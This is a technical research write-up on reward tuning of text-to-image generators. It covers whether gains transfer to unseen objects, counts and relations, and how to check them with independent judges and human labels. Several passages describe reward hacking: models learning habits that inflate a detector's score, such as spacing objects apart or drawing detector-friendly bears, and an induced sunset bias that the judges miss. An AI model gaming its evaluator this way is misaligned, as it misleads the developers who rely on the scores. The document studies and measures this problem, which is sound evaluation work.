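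A brief search found no study of image generators that holds out such pairs during reward tuning. The nearest result comes from token-by-token generation. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares supervised training on each token with GRPO, which rewards only the final output. Flow-GRPO is an adaptation of this algorithm. GRPO consistently improved performance on new combinations, and the analysis suggests it reduces overfitting to the combinations in training. This makes a similar result for colours and objects plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

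To hold out an object class, the developer has to remove it from every template and keep related classes on the same side of the split. COCO has separate classes for "bear" and "teddy bear", for example, and training on one could improve results on the other. Liu and colleagues do not say how they chose their 20 classes. The detector also limits the choice, since it can only score classes it can recognize. A violin or a lighthouse would be a stricter test but would need a different scorer.

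Relations are the hardest to separate between training and testing. Holding out "below" while keeping "above" achieves little, because either word can describe the same picture. A cleaner design with the existing scorer would tune on "above" and "below" and test on "left of" and "right of". This would leave plenty of room for improvement. Zhang and Liu found that when SD3.5-M drew both objects, it arranged them as requested in only 21% of images for "left of" and "right of", against 62% for "above" and 45% for "below".

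### Twenty unseen object classes

Liu and colleagues tuned SD3.5-M on prompts covering 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes and tested it on prompts covering the other 20. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on FUDOKI, a discrete flow model. FUDOKI represents a picture as 576 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and generates it by replacing tokens step by step, whereas SD3.5-M adjusts continuous numbers.

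| Skill, unseen objects | SD3.5-M | After tuning | FUDOKI | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Two objects | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Colours | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Position | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Attribute binding | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.560 | 0.772 |

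SD3.5-M gained 26 points on objects left out of its training, compared with 32 when it was trained with Flow-GRPO on all 80 classes and tested on the standard prompts. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on training with the particular object. Position improved the most here as well, but it also fell furthest short of the standard result, at 0.84 instead of 0.99. The comparison is rough because the two results come from separately tuned models and different sets of prompts. A better control would be the 60-class model's score on the 60 classes it was trained on, which the published table does not include.

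FUDOKI gained 21 points on unseen objects and 32 on the standard benchmark. This is useful evidence of transfer in a model that works so differently, but the size of the gain is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues generated all their images with guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence, turned off. On the standard benchmark, the untuned model scores 0.61 without guidance, while its developers published a score of 0.77 with it. If those two scores are comparable, guidance would supply 16 of the 32 points without any training. There is no score for the untuned model with guidance on the unseen objects, so we can't tell how much of the 21-point gain would remain.

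In the single-object row, FUDOKI's score rose by only 2.5 points, which would be two images out of 80 if the test used GenEval's usual four images per prompt. Tuning hardly helped the model draw an unseen object on its own, but it helped a great deal when the prompt asked for two objects or a position. This fits the idea that knowledge of the objects comes from pretraining and that tuning mostly changes how the model combines them.

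Wan and colleagues repeated the standard test with three image seeds, and the gain stayed between 30 and 33 points, so luck in sampling is unlikely to explain a gain of 21 points. But they trained only once with each setting, and a second training run might transfer better or worse.

### Practised and unpractised objects in one run

Zhang and Liu provide the missing control by testing the same tuned model on objects included in training and objects left out of it. They tuned SD3.5-M themselves with Flow-GRPO's reward, using 60 object classes. Because they had only a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, they had to generate 8 images per prompt during training instead of 24.

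Their first run used 14,000 images and covered every skill except single objects. It raised success from 0.46 to 0.53 on prompts made from the 20 held-out classes, and by 5 points on official prompts absent from its training set. This run was evidently enough to produce small gains on objects left out of training, but success on position, the skill with the most room to improve, stayed at 0.18 on the held-out classes.

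The second run therefore used only position prompts. Zhang and Liu tested the model at five points during the run on 59 prompts with two objects from the training prompts, 39 with one, and 49 with none. They also looked separately at the prompts for which the base model had produced no correct image in 32 attempts.

| Training images | Both practised | One practised | Neither practised | Never solved before, both practised | Never solved before, neither practised |
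|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

The three groups had improved equally after 26,000 images but diverged after that. By 78,000 images, the success rate had risen by 36 points on prompts where both objects had been used in tuning and by 23 points where neither had, so nearly two-thirds of the gain transferred. Much less transferred on prompts that the base model had never solved, where the success rate reached 0.45 with objects used in tuning and 0.14 with objects left out.

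This experiment can separate two accounts of how tuning teaches position. If the model learned to follow words like "left", placement should improve for every object at once. If it learned to place objects one at a time, such as cups, then dogs, then chairs, the practised objects should improve first. Unpractised objects did improve, but later and by less, so the results fall between the two accounts and lean towards the second. One unpractised object delayed the improvement about as much as two did. Zhang and Liu conclude that the general skill seems to build up from corrections to individual objects.

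Greater difficulty in placing the held-out objects would explain little of the gap. The released Flow-GRPO model, which was trained on all 80 classes, solved 94% of attempts at the never-solved prompts in the practised group and 84% in the other two groups combined, compared with 45% and 13% in the controlled run. Zhang and Liu reassigned these 46 prompts to the two groups at random 100,000 times, and fewer than one reassignment in 10,000 produced a gap as large as the real one.

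The overall gap, 0.53 against 0.40, is less certain. I assume that success rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The difference between groups of 59 and 49 prompts then has a standard error of about 6 points, so the 13-point gap is only a little more than twice its standard error.

Training on the exact prompt made no measurable difference. Of the 59 prompts that paired two objects from the training prompts, 50 were in the training set and 9 were not, and both groups reached 0.53 after 78,000 images. Nine prompts are too few to exclude a moderate difference, and most of the nine probably had a mirrored version in training. Still, each prompt came up only about once in training, so the model had little opportunity to learn any single one. The ranking therefore lists a new prompt string first, as the weakest test. A benchmark whose prompts are new only in this sense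 can't distinguish a model that can place any object from one that can place only the objects it trained on.

The last 17,000 images improved neither group by more than two points, and Zhang and Liu do not know why. Their experiment is also small, with a single training run of 95,000 images, as many as Flow-GRPO's released configuration generates in about 82 rounds. The random reassignments account for the choice of prompts but not for differences between training runs, so a second run could turn out differently.

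Longer training may close much of the gap. Liu and colleagues' 60-class model scored 0.84 on position with unseen objects, twice the 0.42 in Zhang and Liu's controlled run, although Liu and colleagues used GenEval's official pipeline and Zhang and Liu used the strict rule. Liu and colleagues report only averages, so we can't tell whether the gap also narrowed on prompts the base model never solved.

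### Larger counts and longer prompts

Liu and colleagues also tuned a model on prompts for two, three or four objects and tested it on five or six. Success rose from 0.13 to 0.48, a large improvement, but the model still failed more than half the time, while Flow-GRPO scored 0.95 on counts within the training range. Because the starting points differ so much, odds (successes divided by failures) give a fairer comparison. Tuning multiplied the odds of a correct image by about 6 for the larger counts and by 19 for those within the training range, so the skill extended past four objects but weakened quickly. Separate scores for five and six would show how quickly, and a test on seven or eight would show whether any of the gain remains.

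The evidence on longer prompts is less direct, because none of these three studies changed only the number of clauses between training and testing. The model that Wan and colleagues tuned on GenEval scored 77.86 overall on DPG-Bench, which has longer and more complex prompts, compared with 77.95 before tuning. They suggest the length and complexity of the prompts as one likely reason for the lack of improvement. DPG-Bench also differs from GenEval in subject matter and scoring, so we can't attribute the flat result to the number of clauses alone. The result is consistent with Wang and Ying's finding that tuning barely changed first-attempt scores on GenEval 2 prompts with 9 or 10 parts.

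A controlled test would be easy to build. GenEval's templates never name more than two objects, so a prompt like "a red cup left of a green book and above a blue chair" is new to any model tuned on them, even though the tuning covered each part. If the model succeeds on each part separately but fails on the full prompt, the number of conditions is the likely cause.

None of the three studies held out a relation either. Liu and colleagues come closest, reporting gains on T2I-CompBench++, which includes relations beyond GenEval's four.

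### Errors that transfer with the skill

All the GenEval-style results above come from the same kind of scorer that supplied the reward, so they share its errors. But the gains on 20 unseen classes can't come from fitting the detector one class at a time. A model tuned without the KL penalty learned to draw the sort of bear that the detector accepts, but a model can't learn such a trick for a class that never appears in the reward.

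Some habits can raise the detector's score for any object, such as spacing things apart on a plain background or hiding surplus ones. A model that learns either habit on cups and dogs can use it with zebras, so a higher score on objects left out of training could still come from it. Other rewards have comparable effects. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that widely used reward models for aesthetics, human preference and prompt matching each introduce their own biases into the tuned generator and also share a blind spot.

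Larger counts are especially prone to this problem because crowded objects overlap more. Suppose 25% of a base model's images for "five cups" really show five cups, but the detector merges two of the cups in half of those images. If no wrong images pass, the score is about 0.13, the same as SD3.5-M's. Now suppose tuning only teaches the model to space the cups apart. The detector then accepts every correct image, and the score doubles to 0.25 although the model draws five cups no more often than before. The measured score after tuning is 0.48, so in this example spacing could explain about a third of the gain. Finding the real share requires counting the cups without the detector.

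## Scoring the same images with evaluators unrelated to the reward

A developer can test whether a gain depends on the scorer without generating new images. The existing images from the base and tuned models can be scored again with an evaluator that had no part in the reward, and the gain compared under each scorer. Since the images are the same, any difference between the two gains must come from the scorers. Wang and Ying found a small first-attempt gain on GenEval 2, but that result does not isolate the scorer because the prompts changed as well.

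### TIFA, VQAScore and Soft-TIFA

Most alternatives to a detector are VQA judges, and they differ mainly in what they ask. TIFA, from 2023, uses a language model to turn the prompt into $N$ questions with known answers $a_i$. A vision-language model looks at the image and gives its own answers $\hat a_i$, and the score is the share that match:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

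VQAScore asks a single question about the whole prompt and uses the probability that the model assigns to "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{image},\ \text{"Does this image show \{prompt\}?"})$$

Kamath and colleagues combined the two ideas in Soft-TIFA, which they introduced with GenEval 2. It asks one question for each part of the prompt and takes the probability $P(a_i)$ of the right answer, so a hesitant answer earns partial credit. The score is either the arithmetic or the geometric mean of those probabilities:

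$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i) \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i)\Big)^{1/N}$$

The questions come from the same templates as the prompts, so they cover every part of each prompt. When a language model writes the questions, as in TIFA, it can fail to ask about part of a long prompt.

The prompt "three red cups" specifies an object, a colour and a number. Suppose image A shows three red cups, one of them half hidden, and image B shows five. The probabilities in this example are invented.

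| | Image A (correct) | Image B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cups" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probability of "red" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "three" | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| TIFA | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 0.72 | 0.27 |

The model's most likely count for image A is two, so TIFA marks that answer wrong and gives both images two out of three. The geometric mean separates the images most clearly because one very low probability pulls down the whole product. The VQAScore row doesn't follow from the rows above because it comes from a separate question.

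### Agreement with people on GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues compared these methods with human judgments of images from eight generators. They measured agreement with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50%. All scores below use the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

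| Method | All prompts together | Original prompts only | Rewritten prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| VQAScore | 92.4 | 93.5 | 90.5 |
| TIFA | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

Replacing Qwen3-VL-8B with OpenAI's GPT-4o did not help VQAScore, which then reached 91.2.

AUROC only measures whether a scorer ranks images correctly, and a scorer can do that well while its average is far from the human score. People judged 14.0% of SD3-medium's images and 31.0% of Gemini's fully correct. The geometric mean gave 21.3 and 44.6, partly because wrong images still score above zero. The gap between the two generators is 17 points in the human judgments and 23 in the scorer's results, so an unrelated scorer can exaggerate a gain as well as shrink it.

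Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen's vision-language models as judges and found that VQAScore agreed well with human judgments on generators older than the judge, but less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less on newer generators, possibly because small, separate questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar images. A tuned generator also produces images that the judge's developers never saw, which is a reason to prefer a recent judge and separate questions.

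### What makes two scorers independent

Two scorers can share a backbone (the pretrained network underneath), training data, the wording of their questions, or the rules that turn answers into a score. A different name guarantees none of these. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, list the backbones of many current scorers, and Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *DynEval*, describe the models inside several benchmarks. Three families recur:

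| Backbone | Scorers that use it | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CLIPScore, PickScore, HPS, the original VQAScore, GenEval's colour step | PickScore, HPS and GenEval rewards |
| BLIP and BLIP-2 | ImageReward, T2I-CompBench's attribute scorer, some versions of TIFA | ImageReward as a reward |
| Qwen-VL | Soft-TIFA, Bhatnagar's VQA judge, the evaluator of Marjit and colleagues | the critic of Li and colleagues |

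PickScore and HPS are both built on CLIP, so a model tuned on one and tested on the other is still being scored by a CLIP-based model. Two models can also share only one component. Bhatnagar uses InternVL3.5-8B to choose images and Qwen3-VL-8B to judge them, and notes that the two come from different families but both have a Qwen3 language model.

An evaluator trained on another model's judgments is not independent of that model, even if it has a different backbone. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Evaluation for Text-to-image Generation*, trained MiniCPM-V, an open model, on GPT-4o's assessments of 14,000 images. GPT-4o had given about 43% of those images a 9 on a scale of 0 to 10, and the researchers had to rebalance the data so that the new evaluator would not learn to give high scores as often.

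The wording of the questions makes some difference to the scores even when the backbone stays the same. Ramos and colleagues used one Qwen model to score images in two ways, with a single question about the whole prompt and with separate questions about its parts. The two methods disagreed about which image was better in 19% of pairs, so using both adds useful variety, though they are far from completely independent.

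Evaluators that share a scoring rule can make the same error whatever backbone they use. Many methods that split a prompt into questions count "yes" as the right answer to every question, which fails when a description says something is absent. Ramos and colleagues found that on such descriptions Soft-TIFA picked the correct caption out of four only 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Larger versions of the model did not fix this. GenEval's prompts contain no negation, but its position rule poses a similar problem. Bhatnagar's second judge replaces the reward's detector with OWLv2, which had no part in training any of the generators, but keeps GenEval's rules and its CLIP colour step. It can avoid the old detector's mistake of labelling a toothbrush a bird, but the position rule, which is applied to bounding boxes, would still reject a suitcase under a table.

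### When two judges make the same mistake

Suppose two judges each pass 10% of wrong images. If their errors are independent, both pass the same wrong image 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation $\phi$ and each judge passes a share $f$ of wrong images, the joint rate is

$$P(\text{both pass}) = f^2 + \phi f(1-f)$$

With $\phi = 0.6$, the probability that both judges pass a wrong image is $0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.09 = 0.064$, or 6.4%. When one judge passes a wrong image, the other also passes it 64% of the time, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

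Requiring both judges to pass an image also rejects some correct ones. If each judge passes 90% of correct images, both pass 81% of them when the judges are independent and 86.4% when their correlation is 0.6. A score under this rule therefore usually underestimates accuracy, even though most of the images that pass are correct. Bhatnagar used the rule for his main test, and someone who looked at 50 images that had passed both judges found all 50 correct. With a sample that small, up to about 6% of the passing images could still be wrong.

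To estimate the correlation, we need images that people have labelled. Take the ones they called wrong and count how the two judges' verdicts fall. Suppose that of 500 wrong images, both judges pass 32, each passes another 18 alone, and neither passes the remaining 432. Each judge has then passed 50, and the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation for yes/no data, is

$$\phi = \frac{32 \times 432 - 18 \times 18}{\sqrt{50 \times 450 \times 50 \times 450}} = 0.6$$

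Repeating the calculation on correct images shows whether the judges reject the same ones. The base and tuned models need separate estimates, since tuning may have favoured images that both judges wrongly accept. The tuned model takes more labelling to check. If 90% of its images are correct, finding 500 wrong ones takes about 5,000 labels.

A brief search found no published measurement of this kind for image evaluators, so the nearest evidence comes from text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority of 100 human labels for each item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effectively independent votes among $k$ judges:

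$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

For nine judges, that comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The full panel did no better than its best member. Items that people also found ambiguous explained little of the shortfall.

Choosing judges from different families may not be enough either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten text judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families on one dataset, but slightly fewer on another. Image evaluators' errors could be less correlated than those of text judges, especially between a detector and a VQA judge, or more correlated, since crowded and half-hidden objects are hard for all of them. Until someone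 measures this correlation, I would count agreement between two VQA judges as stronger evidence than one judge's verdict, but weaker than agreement between two independent judges.

### Different scorers suit different skills

An unrelated scorer is useful only if it can judge the skill in question. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scorers with human ratings of 2,400 images in eight categories. The comparison used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the scorer and people rank the images in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The table gives the correlations for seven of the scorers on three skills that GenEval also tests.

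| Scorer | Colour | Position (2D) | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| HPS | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| TIFA | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| DA Score (asks about object–attribute pairs) | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Aesthetic Score (ignores the prompt) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

No scorer has the best result in every column. The best result for position, 0.53, is well below the best for colour, which is a problem because position contributes the most to Flow-GRPO's gain. Kasaei and colleagues also found that the VQA methods gave many images scores close to 1, which makes it hard to distinguish a good generator from a better one. Their images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and other methods of that period, and most of the scorers used backbones of similar age.

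Newer backbones have changed some of these results. Ramos and colleagues tested training-free evaluation methods on eleven backbones. When they changed only VQAScore's backbone, from a 2024 model to Qwen3-VL-4B, its correlation with human judgments rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on one set of images and from 0.48 to 0.61 on another. They conclude that the performance of these methods tracks that of their backbone. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but the same change lowered the correlation from 0.70 to 0.66 on a third set. The method also matters. When both used the same larger Qwen model, VQAScore did better than Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean on the first set (0.70 against 0.55) and slightly worse on the third (0.74 against 0.76).

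Marjit and colleagues provide the most direct comparison on GenEval's own prompts. On images with GenEval's human annotations, the correlation with human judgments was 0.48 for the benchmark's detector scorer, 0.51 for VQAScore, 0.60 for GenEval 2's Soft-TIFA scorer and only 0.07 for CLIPScore. A current VQA judge is therefore a reasonable second scorer for ordinary GenEval images, unlike CLIPScore.

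### Two judges on one tuned model

Some studies from 2026 already use more than one judge. Li and colleagues trained three generators on corrections from a critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, and took their main score from a smaller model in the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B. To check that the gains did not depend on the Qwen family, they also scored the generators with InternVL3.5-38B and ran the original GenEval with its detector.

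| Generator | Qwen judge, before and after | InternVL judge, before and after | GenEval detector, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 45.3 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 77.3 |
| SD3.5-M | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 74.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 |

All nine scores rose. The InternVL judge shows a smaller gain than the Qwen judge for Qwen-Image-2512 and larger gains for the other two generators. We would not expect this pattern if the generators had mainly learned to raise the Qwen judge's scores. However, the InternVL judge is only partly independent, because it probably contains a Qwen language model, as its 8B version does. The detector has a different backbone and different rules, but its scores come from GenEval's prompts, so that column tests transfer to those prompts as well as the change of scorer.

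Li and colleagues also show that judges can miss unrequested changes when their questions cover only the prompt. In one experiment, they told the critic to add warm sunset light to every scene it described. Qwen-Image-2512, trained with a rival method, then put sunsets in most of its images whatever the prompt, yet its GenEval 2 score still rose from 31.8 to 37.6. Soft-TIFA has no questions about lighting that the prompt didn't request, so a second judge using the same questions would also miss the sunsets. The change showed up only when a separate question about sunsets was added.

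### What to make of disagreement

A gain that appears only under the training scorer suggests that the model has learned to score well on that scorer. In the five-cups example, spacing the cups apart doubled the detector's score without changing accuracy. A VQA judge that can count overlapping cups would give the same score before and after. But a judge that can't count to five would also show no gain, even if the improvement were real. Bhatnagar found that his judges counted accurately up to five objects but not six or seven, so he left counts above five out of his prompts. Before interpreting a flat score, a developer should use a few hundred human-labelled images of the same kind to check that the judge can tell correct images from wrong ones.

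If every unrelated scorer shows a smaller gain than the training scorer, part of the original gain may come from images that are easier for the detector to accept, or the new scorers may be less accurate. If a scorer passes a fraction $t$ of correct images and $f$ of wrong ones, and these rates stay the same after tuning, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by $t - f$. Suppose the training scorer shows a gain of 32 points and a VQA judge shows 22. If the judge passes 95% of correct images and 25% of wrong ones, the true gain is $22/0.70$, or about 31 points, which nearly matches the training scorer. If it passes only 5% of wrong images, the true gain is $22/0.90$, or about 24 points. Labelled images are needed to distinguish these cases.

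Sometimes the scorers agree on counting but not on position, or on objects but not on colours. An overall average would hide this, so the comparison should be made skill by skill. When the second scorer shows no gain in a skill, the scoring rule for that skill should be checked first. A judge that assesses the whole picture may reject an arrangement that passes GenEval's rule for boxes, or disagree with CLIP about a borderline shade. For position, a missing gain is also likely to reflect a weak second scorer, since even the best of the 12 scorers agreed only moderately with people.

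The images on which the scorers disagree are the most useful to show to people. People should also check some images that every scorer passed, because errors that all the scorers share produce no disagreement.

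## Checking automatic judges against people on tuned images

A judge that agrees with people on ordinary images can be much less accurate on images that a developer selected using a similar judge, or that come from a model trained with one. Selection and training both favor images that score well, either because they are correct or because they contain errors the judge misses. Images with such errors are rare in a random sample, so a judge can do well in ordinary validation and still fail on selected or tuned images.

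### Why selection concentrates a judge's mistakes

Suppose a generator gets a hard prompt right in 10 of every 100 images. A judge passes 9 of the 10 correct images and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. Its verdict matches a person's on 90 of the 100 images, but half of the 18 images it passes are wrong.

If a developer draws 16 images, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.82^{16}$, or 96%. If the developer keeps one that passes, it is as likely to be wrong as right.

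| | Random image | Selected from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 10% | 48% |
| Passes the judge | 18% | 96% |
| Judge's pass rate on wrong images | 10% | 92% |

The judge is the same in both columns, but it passes 92% of wrong images after selection, up from 10%, because selection discards nearly all the wrong images it would reject. The problem is smaller on easy prompts. If 60 of every 100 images are correct, 54 correct images and 4 wrong ones pass, so about 93% of the selected images are correct. Scoring the selected images with a second judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's.

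Reward tuning applies similar pressure over many rounds, but it changes the images themselves, including the correct ones, rather than only selecting among those the base model already draws. Tuning can therefore raise a judge's pass rate on correct images, wrong images, or both, and we need human labels on tuned images to find out which.

### One tuned image against the best of 16

Bhatnagar collected such labels to find out how many images from the base model a developer has to choose from to match one tuned image. He compared SD3.5-M with the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint on his 398 GenEval-style prompts. Of these, 258 combine COCO objects in harder ways than GenEval does, such as "three books and four bottles", and the rest cover GenEval's six skills with objects outside COCO.

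He chose among the base images with a picker, InternVL3.5-8B, which answers one yes/no question about whether an image shows the prompt. He set the base model's guidance to 7, the value that gave the best selected images on a separate set of prompts. Before generating any test images, he also fixed the main test, which compared the picker's choice from 16 base images with a single tuned image. An image counted as correct only if it passed both the VQA judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the detector judge, which was built on OWLv2.

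By that standard, the tuned image was correct for 68.0% of the prompts and the selected base image for 58.8%. Choosing from 32 images instead of 16 raised the second figure only to 60.3%. But the result depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Selected image minus tuned image, in points | Base images needed with this picker | Base images needed with a perfect picker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | −9.3 | more than 32 | 7.5 |
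| Detector judge alone | −9.6 | more than 32 | 6.3 |
| VQA judge alone | +2.0 | 9.8 | 4.0 |

(A perfect picker always finds an image that the judge passes, if there is one.)

Since the two automatic judges disagreed about which option was better, Bhatnagar had people judge one selected base image and one random tuned image for every prompt. In this first check, people accepted 70.4% of the selected images and 75.9% of the tuned ones, a gap of 5.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 10.3). A second check with a new random draw found a gap of 6.5 points (interval 2.0 to 11.1). The second check is stronger evidence because its analysis was fixed before the draw, while the first was not planned in advance and its result is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two checks are not fully independent, since they used the same prompts and drew from the same stored images.

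In both checks, the whole gap came from prompts that ask for a position, where the selected images were 37 and 39 points behind. On the other prompts they were about 2 points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a picker with 38 billion parameters instead of 8 billion narrowed the overall gap to 2.3 points, but its choices were still 34 points behind on position prompts.

In a third check, people judged the perfect picker's choices. When the picker relied on the automatic judges' verdicts, its choice from 8 base images was 9.3 points less accurate than a tuned image, and its choice from 32 was 4.8 points less accurate. When a person searched the images, 8 base images included a correct one for 79.1% of the prompts, the same as the share of tuned images that people accepted. One tuned image is therefore equivalent to about 8 base images on average when a person chooses. This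 average is of little use for planning, though, because matching a tuned image takes far more base images for position prompts than for the others.

### How each judge went wrong

The human labels show how often each judge passes correct and wrong images of each kind. Bhatnagar later scored the same images with two more VQA judges. Idefics3-8B has a different developer and language model from his original judge, and Qwen3-VL-32B is a version of the original that is four times as large. Each cell gives the result of the first check, then the second.

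| Judge | Selected minus tuned, in points | Correct selected images passed | Correct tuned images passed | Wrong selected images passed | Wrong tuned images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −5.5, −6.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Detector judge | −10.8, −10.3 | 78.9%, 75.6% | 89.7%, 86.7% | 13.6%, 16.5% | 9.4%, 6.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.5, +3.5 | 95.0%, 93.3% | 95.0%, 94.2% | 34.7%, 40.9% | 18.8%, 6.7% |
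| Idefics3-8B | −3.8, −0.8 | 86.4%, 85.9% | 92.1%, 90.0% | 32.2%, 35.7% | 17.7%, 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −1.5, −0.8 | 90.7%, 89.8% | 94.4%, 94.2% | 33.1%, 35.7% | 14.6%, 7.9% |

In the first check, Qwen3-VL-8B passed 95% of the correct images of both kinds, but it passed 34.7% of the wrong selected images and only 18.8% of the wrong tuned ones. This difference removes the gap between the selected images, of which 70.4% were correct, and the tuned images, of which 75.9% were. The expected score is $s = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$, where $p$ is the share of images that are correct, and $t$ and $f$ are the shares of correct and wrong images that the judge passes. For the selected images, this gives $0.704 \times 0.950 + 0.296 \times 0.347$, or 77%. For the tuned images, it gives $0.759 \times 0.950 + 0.241 \times 0.188$, which is also 77%.

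Bhatnagar attributes this to the selection. The picker, another vision-language model, had chosen each of these images over 15 others, so the wrong ones tend to have errors that such models miss. Raising the required answer probability from 0.5 to 0.82 did not help, as the judge still passed 40% of the wrong selected images in the second check. The effect was largest on position prompts, where the gaps were 37 and 39 points when people checked the images but 6 and 10 when the judge did.

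Changing the judge's model family or size is not a reliable remedy for the mistakes that the picker and Qwen3-VL-8B share. Both contain a Qwen3 language model, which could have explained those mistakes, but Idefics3-8B does not, and it also passed about a third of the wrong selected images, as did the larger Qwen model. Idefics3-8B came closest to the human result in the first check, but partly because it also rejected more of the correct selected images, which offset some of its wrong acceptances.

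The detector judge made the opposite error. It rarely passed wrong images, but it passed correct tuned images more often than correct selected ones, so it overstated the tuned model's lead. Most of the difference came from prompts with colours. On those, it passed 82% of the correct tuned images in the first check and 61% of the correct selected images. On the other prompts, the difference was about 5 points.

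Some of the bias may come from the CLIP colour classifier, which this judge shares with the reward. Bhatnagar replaced it with SigLIP, a similar model trained separately, and kept everything else the same. The difference on colour prompts fell from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1 to 12.6 in the second, so the shared classifier explains at most part of the bias. He suggests that tuning trained the model to draw colours that are easy to classify one object at a time, but he did not test this. Larger objects do not explain the bias, because the tuned model draws smaller ones, which cover 17% of the image on average, compared with 30% for the base model.

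The same pattern appears on FLUX.1-dev and a version of it tuned on GenEval. The selected images were 8.1 points behind when both judges had to pass an image and 0.3 points ahead when only the VQA judge had to. No one has labelled those images, so we can't tell how large the real gap is.

### What the labels show about the tuning gain

These labels also measure how much more often a single tuned image is correct than a single base image, which is what matters most to a user. In the third check, people accepted 58.0% of randomly chosen base images and 79.1% of tuned ones.

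| Prompts | Base image, judged by people | Tuned image, judged by people | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 398 | 58.0% | 79.1% | 21.1 |
| 319 without a position | 65.8% | 75.9% | 10.1 |
| 79 with a position | 26.6% | 92.4% | 65.8 |

If we treat the two sets of images as independent samples, the 95% interval around the overall gain is about ±6 points. The gain is clearly real, although automatic scoring exaggerated it. When both judges had to pass an image, accuracy rose 26.8 points, from 41.2% to 68.0%.

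The judges exaggerated the gain because they missed more of the base model's correct images than of the tuned model's. In a smaller sample of 80 prompts, they jointly passed 78% of the correct base images and 90% of the correct tuned ones. This is direct evidence that tuning makes correct images easier for a detector to recognise, for which the audit of GenEval's detector gave only indirect evidence.

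The labels also provide the detector's pass rate on the tuned model's wrong images, which was missing from that audit. The detector would have had to pass 83% of those images for the Flow-GRPO gain to be entirely false, and 64% for half of it to be false. Bhatnagar ran GenEval's official scorer on the 258 prompts with COCO objects, and it passed 12% of the wrong tuned images in the first check and 7% in the second. His prompts are harder than GenEval's, so the rate on the original benchmark may differ, but it would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion. Tuning seems to have made this model's correct images easier to recognise without teaching it to produce wrong images that the detector accepts.

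That conclusion applies to one checkpoint, trained with a detector's outputs as the reward and a KL penalty. A model tuned on a VQA judge's answers could learn to exploit mistakes like those the picker found, so its images would need their own human labels.

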